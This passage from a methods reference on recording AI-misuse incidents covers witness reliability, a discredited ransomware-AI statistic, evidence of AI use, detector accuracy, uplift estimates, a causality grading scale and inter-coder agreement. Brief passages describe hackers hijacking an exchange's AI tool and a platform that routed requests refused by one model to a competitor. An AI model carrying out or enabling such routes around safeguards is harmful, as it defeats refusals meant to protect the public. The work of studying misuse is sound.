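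Interviewers forget things too. Danzig told VICE that Aum members had murdered a critical lawyer "along with his wife and children", but his own report records only one child, a one-year-old son. Japan executed Nakagawa and the other condemned members in July 2018, so researchers can no longer question them. They could still compare Danzig's report with *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, whose author separately interviewed six of the prisoners, including Nakagawa.

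### A true story in the wrong place

Shin Dong-hyuk was the best-known survivor of North Korea's prison camps. Blaine Harden told his story in *Escape from Camp 14* (2012), which appeared in 27 languages, and Shin testified to a UN inquiry. Shin himself was the source for the book, the television interviews and the testimony, although his story had seemed well documented, according to GBH's *The challenge of fact checking North Korea* (2015).

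In January 2015, Shin admitted that parts of his story were untrue. He had said he spent his whole life before his escape in Camp 14, a brutal prison that inmates did not expect to leave alive. According to Newser's *North Korea defector walks back parts of his story*, he now said he had spent most of that time in the less harsh Camp 18. Christian Today's *North Korean prisoner retracts some details in his bestseller* adds that he now described two escapes to China, from two different camps. He also changed his account of his torture.

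Harden rechecked the story and separated what he could corroborate from what he couldn't. KNKX reported that some details were consistent with the scars on Shin's body. Scars are good evidence of violent injury, but they can't show the camp or year in which it happened. A careful coder would therefore record the torture as supported and its place and date as disputed. But the place is the most important detail for a researcher comparing conditions in the two camps, and Shin's original testimony would have badly misled them.

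Other defectors may have doubted the story before Harden did. According to The Star's *Tragedy of a North Korean defector* (2015), questions about it seemed to have circulated among them for some time. Researchers could have asked them, although defectors competing for attention and funding may have other reasons to doubt one another.

Experts told Kim (2015) that the admission damaged Shin's credibility but not that of all defectors. The UN inquiry had heard from more than 80 witnesses and experts in public and interviewed about 240 people in private, so its main findings did not depend on him.

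### Do people who leave give a distorted picture?

Sociologists of religion have argued about how far to trust defectors since the 1970s, when former members of new religious movements began to accuse the movements of brainwashing. Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist, was among the most sceptical. In a 1994 essay that the Church of Scientology has circulated, he argued that neither scholars nor courts could readily treat apostates, people who leave a religion and turn against it, as reliable witnesses. He thought they need to explain why they joined, so they rehearse a story in which the group deceived them.

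Some research supports part of this argument. Stuart Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial movements. About two thirds said they were wiser for the experience, and only 9% said that the group had duped or brainwashed them. Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church and found that those who had contact with deprogrammers or anti-cult organisations were more likely to describe their time in the church as brainwashing. People who had the most contact may also have had the worst experiences, so coaching may not have caused the difference. But a researcher who finds witnesses only through a campaign group will probably hear a more negative account than the average former member would give.

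These studies mostly measured how people interpreted their past. A woman who now calls her conversion brainwashing may still remember correctly how many hours she slept and who took her money. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki compared accounts from people who had left religious communities with accounts from people who had stayed, and found them about equally reliable. Current members have incentives too, since they may want to protect the group or fear punishment for criticising it.

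The Aum case shows the risk of trusting members who stay in a group. In May 1995, a small group of American scholars and a lawyer travelled to Japan at the sect's expense to investigate possible religious persecution. They relied partly on material from the sect and publicly doubted that Aum could have made the gas used in the subway, although some of its senior members knew that it had.

On balance, leaving a group does not by itself make a witness unreliable. Their reliability depends more on how they left, whom they have talked to since, and what they are describing, all of which researchers can record.

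### Coding what a witness says

Each claim in a witness's testimony should have its own row, because one interview can contain an eyewitness account, a rumour and a forecast. Ackerman and Pinson score whole documents, which is too coarse for this. Each row should have a field for how the witness knew: they saw it, did it, heard it from a named person, heard it from an unknown source, or inferred it. Alibek's interviews would then produce several rows of strong evidence on Biopreparat, a second-hand row on the date of the Sverdlovsk leak, and a row of opinion on Iraq.

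Even when claims are coded separately, the witness's record should still count. Curveball invented an event that he said he had witnessed, so his other unsupported claims deserve no weight. An honest mistake about something a witness only heard from others, such as the date of the Sverdlovsk leak, should reduce the witness's credibility far less.

The row should also show what the witness stood to gain and when, because an account that becomes more dramatic just before an asylum decision deserves more suspicion than one the witness gave years earlier. Statements against the speaker's interest are usually more believable. When Danzig asked Nakagawa whether, while in the sect, he had regretted later acts of violence, he answered, "Unfortunately, no", which could hardly have helped him. Even so, a condemned prisoner may hope that cooperation will delay his execution.

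Coders should keep a witness's original words and, if possible, the questions that prompted them. Two witnesses count as independent only if they had no contact with each other and had not read the same accounts. Two Aum members recalled that contamination had spoiled one of the sect's biological products, but they had followed the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. A document from the time is usually better than a second witness's memory, provided the first witness didn't write it or choose it selectively.

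Every conclusion needs a link to the testimony behind it. In May 2002, the Defense Department's intelligence service issued a notice that one source on Iraq was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report. Analysts began using the report again within about two months, and Colin Powell drew on it in his February 2003 speech. Editors of a misuse database could make the same mistake if they mark a witness as unreliable in one entry but leave unchanged three others that rely on the same interview.

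### Testimony about AI misuse

Former workers from scam compounds are probably the most useful insiders on AI-enabled fraud. Gangs had trafficked many of them and forced them to defraud people online. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who was held in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand, told Reuters in September 2025 that scammers used ChatGPT more than any other AI tool. He could report directly on his own work and that of people near him, but he could not have seen what scammers used in hundreds of other compounds.

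Workers like him may also have reasons to shape their stories. Police in several countries have treated some of them as offenders, so they benefit from stressing that they were coerced. This could distort their accounts of how willingly they took part, but it is much less likely to affect what they say about which chatbot they used to write a message.

Documents can make this kind of testimony much stronger. In January 2026, WIRED published the story of Mohammad Muzahir, an Indian engineer who contacted one of its reporters from inside a compound in Laos and sent internal chats and training material. Staff wrote the chats for one another, not for a journalist, so they provide a check on his description of the operation, including its use of AI tools. But he chose what to send, and a set of chats with many references to AI might reflect what he thought would interest a technology magazine.

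Former employees of AI companies see misuse from the company's side. Steven Adler, who led product safety work at OpenAI, wrote in the New York Times in October 2025 about a problem his team had found in 2021. Players of a text adventure game that ran on the company's model were generating sexual stories, some involving children. Press coverage from 2021 describes the same problem in the game AI Dungeon, whose maker introduced new filters that spring. Adler also argued that the public should not simply trust OpenAI's assurances about its plan to allow erotic content for adults. He had left the company in 2024, so he could no longer observe its safeguards.

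| Claim | How the witness knew | What could check it | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in Okindo's compound used ChatGPT | Saw it | Chat logs, or a worker from the same compound with no contact with him | Plausible, one witness |
| Scammers use ChatGPT more than other AI tools | Inferred from a small part of the industry | A survey of workers from many compounds | Opinion, unsuitable for estimating market share |
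| Game players generated abusive stories in 2021 | Saw it at work | Press coverage and the game maker's statements from 2021 | Corroborated |
| OpenAI's recent assurances are insufficient | Judged it from outside | Company data or an outside audit | Opinion |

Finding more witnesses doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In early 2025, thousands of people came out of compounds in Myanmar, and many waited together for weeks before they could go home, which gave them plenty of time to compare stories. Twenty interviews from one holding camp might therefore contain fewer independent accounts than four interviews with people who left different compounds in different months.

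Interviewers should first ask how the workers wrote messages and handled video calls, and bring up AI only afterwards. If the first question is "Did you use ChatGPT?", a worker who used an unnamed translation program may well say yes. Researchers should also look for people whose gangs tried AI and dropped it, because journalists looking for AI crime have little reason to interview them. Employees are more likely to hand over documents when the law protects them, so researchers will tend to see more cases from countries that offer that protection.

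## How should a record state what AI contributed?

A record of an AI misuse incident should say separately whether the offender used AI, what they used it for, and what difference it made. Duncan Okindo's testimony can establish that workers in his compound used ChatGPT, but not how much less they would have stolen without it. An extortionist might use a chatbot to translate a ransom note that a free translation website would have handled just as well. The extortionist certainly used AI, but only for a minor task, and it made almost no difference. A database with a single "AI-enabled" column would describe this case the same way as a theft in which AI agents chose the victims, broke in and copied the data.

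### The paper that blamed AI for 80.83% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) reported that criminals who used AI were behind 80.83% of the ransomware events recorded in 2024. Two of the authors were at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two were at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

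The percentage is 2,272 attacks divided by 2,811. The 2,272 is the sum of all the attacks the paper lists for eight groups in 2024.

| Group | Attacks | Source that the paper cites for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | US government advisory |
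| ALPHV | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's blog post |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Security company's analysis of the group |
| Total | 2,272 | |

(One of the paper's tables swaps the totals for BlackBasta and ALPHV, which doesn't affect the sum.)

In effect, the paper classified a group as an AI user and then counted every attack the group made as AI-assisted, whether or not the group used AI in that attack.

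The evidence about the groups is also thin. Only the sources for Akira and FunkSec mention AI in their titles, and the Akira source is a forecast for the following year. *#StopRansomware* (2024), the advisory on RansomHub from the FBI, CISA, MS-ISAC and HHS, describes phishing emails, known software flaws and guessed passwords, and lists widely available hacking tools, none of which is an AI system.

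If only FunkSec's attacks count, the share falls to 74 ÷ 2,811, or 2.6%. Even that is generous, because Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025), which the paper cites, judges only that the group "likely" had AI help in writing its tools. It also found that many of the datasets the group leaked came from older hacks by other people, and The Record noted that none of the victims listed on FunkSec's website had publicly confirmed an attack. The 2.6% is the share of attacks for which the paper's sources offer much evidence of AI. It is not an estimate of how much ransomware involved AI, because other groups may have used it without anyone noticing.

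The denominator is wrong too. The paper presents 2,811 as the number of ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024. But the 2024 figures for the ten groups in a later table add up to exactly 2,811, so the denominator seems to leave out every other group. The two groups that appear only in the denominator, Play and Medusa, are in a table of "AI associated" groups, so by the paper's own labels the share should have been 100%.

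The claim grew stronger as it spread. Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". MIT Sloan then published a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, objected that the paper counted a group as using AI if the group was known to use AI for any purpose, and never explained how this was known. He added that several of the groups it named had died out before 2023. Kevin Beaumont called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and pointed to the paper's claims about Emotet, malware that he said had not existed for years. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as AI-powered attacks.

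How an intruder got in doesn't show whether a person or AI did the work. The intrusions in Anthropic's September 2026 report relied on stolen credentials and unpatched devices, but the intruders delegated much of the work to AI. Beaumont's broader argument, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, therefore goes too far. He concludes that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing" because companies that respond to intrusions keep finding the same old ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

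Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Techzine reported that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The paper recommends AI-driven tools for measuring cyber risk and cites a Safe Security web page in support. Such a conflict is a good reason to check the paper's number, but problems with the arithmetic and sources discredit it.

MIT Sloan took the paper down, left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", and gave the blog post a more neutral title. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point seems hard to reconcile with the paper, which reported AI use in ransomware to two decimal places. TechRadar had repeated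 the claim in an earlier story, and Pixel Envy found that the new article did not mention that story or lead to a correction.

### What can show that an offender used AI?

An AI company's logs are usually the best evidence that AI was used, and they also show what it was used for. For *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, to classify the behaviour of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Misuse databases could use the same catalogue to record what hackers used AI for, instead of inventing their own categories.

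Logs are weaker evidence of what happened after the model responded. Anthropic says it can no longer observe an influence operation once the operation goes live. Its investigators can sometimes find the model's output in public, as when a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, exactly matched text from Claude. In another case, they inferred the result from the user's next request. A group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket, then returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

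An offender may have used another model, so an empty log doesn't show that they worked without AI. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* reports that criminals split tasks between several models and are increasingly interested in running open models themselves.

A seized phone or laptop can fill part of this gap, because it may hold dated conversations with several chatbots. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. In such cases, the dates can help show whether someone got the idea from a chatbot or only asked it about practical details after making a plan.

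Malicious programs can also contain traces of AI. Check Point Research noticed that the FunkSec gang's code had extensive comments in perfect English, while its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. This contrast is better evidence of AI use than tidy comments alone, although the programmer could have copied the code. FunkSec also said that it used AI, but this adds little evidence because Check Point Research thought the group mainly wanted attention, which would give it good reason to boast about AI.

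Other programs contain clear evidence that they use AI. The security company ESET found PromptLock, a program containing written instructions for a language model, which then generated malicious scripts. PromptLock was a prototype by university researchers, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, but ESET had thought it was the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild. The code proved that the program used AI, but not that anyone had used it to commit a crime.

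### How reliable are AI detectors?

If an email or recording is all that remains of a case, a coder may want to run it through a detector, a program that estimates whether AI made it. Text detectors used to be poor, but the best are now much better. OpenAI reported that its own detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and withdrew it in 2023. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors and found that one, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind. It stayed accurate on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text altered by software meant to disguise AI writing. An open-source detector did far worse, so "flagged by a detector" is weak evidence if the record doesn't name the detector. Pangram's results on reviews and news articles may not apply to scam messages or to text from newer models.

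Even a good detector produces many false alarms when AI-written messages are rare. Suppose AI wrote 500 of 10,000 scam messages, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 475 AI-written messages and 190 human-written ones, so 29% of its flags will be wrong.

Detectors for images, audio and video are less dependable. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on deepfakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, open-source detectors scored 45 to 50% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators have improved a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to a video made in late 2026. A hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is stronger evidence when present, but its absence means little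 because many tools don't add one.

Coders should record which version of a detector they used and when. A detector can't show whether a human-written message would have worked just as well.

### Compared with what?

Uplift is the hardest part to establish because it is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with something that didn't:

uplift = harm with AI − harm the same offender would have caused without it

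Suppose a fraudster writes to 1,000 people a day with a chatbot's help and cheats ten of them. Without the chatbot, he would have written to 300 and cheated four. The chatbot's uplift is six victims a day, so a database that attributed all ten to AI would overstate AI's contribution.

Anthropic makes the same comparison and judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. On speed, one intruder went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. On scale, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Depth seems to mean how far an offender gets with each target. For example, the same activist turned stolen records into a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

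All these figures describe what happened with AI. To say what would have happened without it, Anthropic relies on its judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This judgement is plausible, and Anthropic's investigators know the field, but it isn't a measurement. Comparing a group's breaches before and after it adopted AI would be much more convincing.

What AI contributed also depends on what the attacker would have done without it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Of those who got a generic message, 12% clicked on the link, compared with 54% of those who got a message researched and written by AI and 54% of those who got one from human experts. For a criminal who would otherwise have sent the generic email,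 AI would have more than quadrupled the click rate. It would not have raised an expert's click rate, but it would have saved the expert a lot of time.

Someone who can't get help from one model may get it from another. Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers that automatically sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Claude contributed nothing to answering those requests, but the researchers could still get AI help. A record should therefore specify whether the outcome is compared with what would have happened with no AI at all or with the next best model.

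Companies often point out that the information was already public, as OpenAI did after the Las Vegas explosion. This is relevant because a search engine might have served the attacker equally well. But a chatbot can also save time by finding the right information and explaining it, so public availability doesn't show that the AI contributed nothing.

The amount of AI involved is a poor substitute for uplift, because the two can differ widely. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic still judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical". That is a low estimate for help that included study design, and Anthropic benefits from a low estimate. But the researcher was using older, weaker models, which supports the company's view that the uplift was limited. Anthropic does not allege that the researcher meant harm, so this may not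 be a case of misuse.

Autonomy is no better as a measure. In several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step.

The amount of output can also be a misleading measure of what AI contributed. One commercial influence operation used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers. Anthropic placed the operation in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. Russian state media reached far more people because they already had broadcast channels. AI greatly increased the number of articles on the fake news sites but probably had little effect on public opinion.

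Ransomware was profitable before gangs had chatbots. *Beyond the Hype*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that most cybercriminals are followers rather than innovators, and that ransomware has changed mainly through new business strategies. Most gangs would therefore probably have kept attacking without AI. Siegel and colleagues count 2,262 attacks by the eight groups in 2023 and 2,272 in 2024, almost no change, although their paper describes a "dramatic surge". These figures are doubtful, since they include 34 attacks by FunkSec in 2023, before the group emerged. They also don't rule out that AI helped the gangs, because police disrupted LockBit in February 2024 and the total might have fallen without AI.

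### How doctors decide whether a drug was to blame

Drug-safety specialists have a similar problem. A patient takes a new medicine and develops a rash, which could also have come from an infection or another drug. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the medicine, so specialists grade how likely it is that the drug was responsible.

One widely used scale for judging whether a drug caused a reaction is WHO-UMC, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. A "certain" reaction has plausible timing, no other explanation, and a plausible response when the patient stops the drug. It must also be a recognisable effect, and if necessary doctors confirm it by giving the drug again. For "probable", other causes must be unlikely and the patient must improve after stopping the drug, but doctors need not give it again. A reaction is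 "possible" if the timing fits but another illness or drug could also explain it, and "unlikely" if the timing is poor and there are other plausible explanations. Specialists use "conditional" while they wait for more data, and "unassessable" when the information is inadequate or contradictory and cannot be supplemented.

Naranjo and colleagues (1981) turned the same reasoning into ten scored questions in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. A reaction gets two points if it began after the patient took the drug, two if it returned when the patient took the drug again, and two if no other cause could explain it. It loses a point if another cause could. A score of nine or more means "definite", five to eight "probable", one to four "possible", and zero or less "doubtful".

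When scoring whether a drug caused a patient's reaction, earlier conclusive reports that the drug can cause it add only one point out of a possible 13. Siegel and colleagues relied entirely on a group's reputation for using AI, which is the equivalent kind of evidence.

The closest equivalent to stopping a drug is banning an account. If an operation stalls after a ban, AI probably mattered to it. But the test often fails because offenders regain access. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform, the operator was back within days. An operation can also survive a ban because it no longer needs the banned account. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, and the system runs on local models. Banning the consultant interrupted further development but didn't affect the system already built.

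Naranjo's point system would not transfer well to AI misuse. Some of the questions, such as those about placebos and drug levels in the blood, have no counterpart, and a numerical total would look more precise than the evidence allows. The WHO-UMC categories are easier to adapt. They need one major change, because doctors usually know that the patient took the drug, whereas it is often uncertain both whether AI was used and what effect it had.

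### A scale for AI's role

The scale below is an illustration created for this reference. It is based on the WHO-UMC categories, and no database uses it. A coder applies it once to the use of AI and once to the difference AI made, and describes the purpose in words.

| Grade | The offender used AI in this event | AI made a material difference |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Logs, a device or matching output tie AI to the event, and no other explanation fits | A close comparison, such as the offender's results before and after adopting AI, shows a clear change with no other likely cause |
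| Probable | Specific evidence points to AI, and other explanations are unlikely | The offender lacked the skill, staff or time to do the same without AI |
| Possible | Timing, style or a detector's result suggests AI, but other explanations also fit | AI did useful work, but the offender might have managed without it |
| Unlikely | The evidence favours an explanation without AI | AI did only a minor task, or an equally good substitute was at hand |
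| Pending | Investigators expect more evidence | Investigators expect more evidence |
| Unassessable | The evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The evidence is missing or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The evidence must concern the event itself, not just the group behind it. The grade for whether AI made a difference can't be higher than the grade for whether AI was used, because AI that nobody used can't have changed anything. Whether the event happened needs its own rating, such as source-derived validity.

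Three of the cases above would come out as follows, with "no AI" as the comparison.

| Case | Use | Purpose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A LockBit attack counted by Siegel and colleagues | Unassessable | None stated | Unassessable |
| An attack with FunkSec's own ransomware | Probable | Writing the malicious program | Possible |
| The French-speaking activist's campaign | Certain | Finding weaknesses, writing tools and organising stolen data | Probable |

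### A hijacked tool and a presumed cause

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

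The theft still counts as AI misuse, because the hackers deliberately used an AI system for harm. But a reader who saw only "AI used: yes" would probably assume the hackers brought their own chatbot, and conclude that AI companies need better safeguards. This case is more about what a business allows its own AI tools to access, so the record needs a field for whose system was used. "Probable" is a fair grade for whether AI was used, since Binance is well placed to know what happened on its systems but also has an interest in how the public sees the theft.

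We can't tell from Segal's argument how much difference the tool made, because a step can be the only new one and still be essential. The theft depended on the tool if it was the hackers' only practical route to the money, but the tool hardly mattered if a stolen employee password would have worked equally well. "Possible" is the right grade until investigators establish which it was. Counting this one case would add $6.3 billion to any total of losses from AI-enabled crime, so anyone who publishes such a total should give a separate figure for each grade.

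Japan's case is harder because the evidence concerns the total number of breaches rather than individual ones. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes a belief that many of the breaches involve AI.

At the spring rate, the regulator would have received at most about 100 reports in 16 days, so more than 700 need an explanation. Hackers with better AI tools would fit the timing, but so would a newly discovered flaw in popular software, or a breach at one supplier that led hundreds of its customers to file reports. Even if AI caused the whole increase, about 100 of the breaches would have happened anyway, and no one could tell from the total which ones.

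A coder should therefore grade the use of AI in each breach as no more than "possible", leave the purpose blank, and mark the difference AI made as "pending" if an investigation is under way. The regulator could learn more by having investigators look for evidence of AI in the same way in random samples of 50 breaches from October and 50 from the spring. If they found it about equally often in both, the case for blaming AI for the surge would be much weaker.

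## How can different coders be made to reach the same answers?

A grade such as "probable" is useful only if another coder who reads the same reports would give the same grade. Researchers try to ensure this with a codebook, a written set of rules for turning reports into rows of data. They then measure inter-coder agreement, which is how often people or models give the same answer when they code the same cases independently.

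### What a codebook has to settle

A codebook first needs rules for which events to include. *The Agent Incident Registry* excludes deepfakes, although about half of the AI Incident Database's cases for 2025 involved fake audio, video or images. Allmendinger and colleagues took only cases of actual harm from the OECD's monitor, which left out its foiled attempts. Both rules suit those projects, but a misuse database that copied either would miss much of its subject. Allmendinger and colleagues also have a rule worth copying, which is that spyware and ordinary malware don't count as AI systems unless the source describes AI as part of how they work.

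Coders also need an "unknown" value. Under the same codebook, coders must support every label with an exact quotation from the source and enter "unknown" if no passage supports a value. They may not fill the gap from general knowledge.

"Unknown" is different from "no". Suppose that of 100 phone scam reports, 30 establish that the voice was cloned, 10 establish that it was a real person's, and 60 leave it unclear. Coders who count the 60 as "no" will conclude that 30% of the scams used cloned voices, while coders who drop the 60 will conclude that 75% did. The evidence supports only a range, from 30% if none of the 60 voices were cloned to 90% if all of them were.

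*The Agent Incident Registry* includes 113 records in which it is debatable whether the AI agent itself acted. As coded, 33% of all the records in which an agent acted involved real harm. That share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%, depending on how coders classify the debatable records.

### One scam campaign, four counts

The unit of count is what one row stands for. A gang might make 12 deepfake videos of a well-known banker to advertise a fake investment scheme, post them from 40 accounts, and take money from 900 people.

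| Unit | Count | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 1 | How many groups are running such scams |
| Video | 12 | How much fake material they make |
| Account | 40 | How much work platforms face in removing it |
| Victim | 900 | How many people lose money |

The choice of what to count affects trends as well as totals. If platforms start deleting the gang's accounts faster, it might open 120 accounts the following year and cheat only 600 people. Accounts would triple while victims fell by a third. The choice also affects proportions. In a database containing this deepfake campaign and nine other campaigns with one victim each, the deepfake campaign accounts for 10% of the campaigns and 99% of the victims.

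The safest approach is to give the campaign one row and link the accounts, videos and victims to it, so that readers can count whichever they need.

When a count mixes units, a few entries can account for most of the total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. These aren't cases of misuse, but they raise the same counting problem. For 2025, the researchers found 12 matching entries, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Six entries concerned individual people, but nearly all of the estimated instances came from two others, one based on an OpenAI statement about its users and one on a review of chatbot personas across several platforms.

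Some harms are hard to divide into incidents. Paeth and colleagues, who have edited the database, cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, when the harm ended, or whether each family's case should be a separate incident. Other harms affect a whole society and may have no identifiable victim. The editors also warn that even compulsory reporting would leave gaps, because some facts are permanently lost, for example when nobody kept adequate logs.

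Many failures repeat in almost the same form, so the editors proposed classing them as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes, type of harm and AI system. Variants make sense for a translation program that keeps making the same mistake, but they suit misuse less well. If pupils at 100 schools used the same app to make fake nude images of classmates, 99 of the cases could become variants of the first, even though each had its own offenders and victims.

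### Merging duplicates

The same event often enters a database several times. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for self-harm cases, they got 77 matches for 2025. Only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots.

*The Agent Incident Registry* began with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and ended with 487 records after its curator merged 115 duplicates. It lists which candidates went into each record, so a user who disagrees with a merge can undo it.

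Allmendinger and colleagues count a harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, together with any lawsuits, investigations or fines that follow. Their software groups similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model then determines which describe the same incident. The model keeps records separate when the match is uncertain, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one of them, while a duplicate can still be found later. This is a sensible default, but it tends to make the total too high.

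### Why codebooks need dates

Each row should include the codebook version used, because categories change. The AI Incident Database describes MIT's taxonomy of AI risks as having 23 subdomains. Allmendinger and colleagues use 24, including a new one for harm from several AI agents interacting. Before that subdomain existed, coders would have had to put such cases in another one.

A change of definition is harder to notice. The AI Incident Database's page includes cheating and plagiarism in subdomain 4.3, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Allmendinger and colleagues define the subdomain as using AI to defraud, impersonate, extort or manipulate specific targets. A case of a student submitting a chatbot's essay belongs in 4.3 under the first definition but probably not under the second. When editors change a rule, they should keep the old labels and recode a sample of old cases under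 the new rule, to show how much of any jump in the numbers comes from the change.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases to which two coders give the same answer. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

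κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read the same 100 reports and decide whether each one involves planning a violent attack.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
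|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Coder A: no | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 reports, so p_o is 0.92. By chance, they would both answer "yes" in 0.06 × 0.06 of cases and both answer "no" in 0.94 × 0.94, which makes p_e 0.887.

κ = (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Agreement of 92% sounds excellent, but of the ten reports that at least one coder marked "yes", they agreed on only two.

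Kappa depends partly on how common a category is. If each coder had answered "yes" half the time and they had still agreed on 92 reports, kappa would be 0.84. Researchers should therefore publish the full table as well as kappa, especially for rare kinds of misuse.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (D_o ÷ D_e)

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the answers at random. In the example, D_o is 0.08. The coders gave 200 answers, of which 12 were "yes", so D_e, the probability that two answers drawn at random differ, is 2 × 12 × 188 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.113. Alpha is 1 − (0.08 ÷ 0.113) = 0.29, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

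Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than Cohen's kappa because it works with any number of coders and with missing answers. It can also count a disagreement between "certain" and "probable" as smaller than one between "certain" and "unlikely", which suits a graded scale for AI's role. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

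### How well do people agree?

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reported agreement between coders below 0.80 on all three of its measures. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, the mechanism most directly behind the harm. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag that marked a plausible worst case when the reports didn't confirm how much harm had occurred. The paper treats all its findings about failure modes as provisional.

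The distinction between improper and malicious use was among those the coders agreed on least, so the study's count of 228 cases of malicious use is uncertain. Misuse researchers need coders to draw this distinction consistently.

Its rule of one failure mode per incident can also obscure deliberate misuse. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, and the study codes this as malicious use. But only 100 of its 447 cases of sexualisation or sexual exploitation have that code. It codes another 138 as violations of contextual norms, meaning expectations about matters such as consent and age-appropriateness, and 78 as failures to comply with regulations. Many of those cases may also involve deliberate misuse, so a search for "malicious use" could miss them. A separate yes-or-no field for deliberate misuse would avoid this.

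The coders settled their disagreements by discussion, so the published labels may be better than you would expect from the 0.67. But another team discussing the same cases might settle them differently.

Paeth and colleagues give no figure for how closely annotators agreed when they applied the harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to 214 incidents. They report that repeatedly revising the definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. The AI Incident Database hosts individual annotators' labels, so an outsider could probably calculate the agreement.

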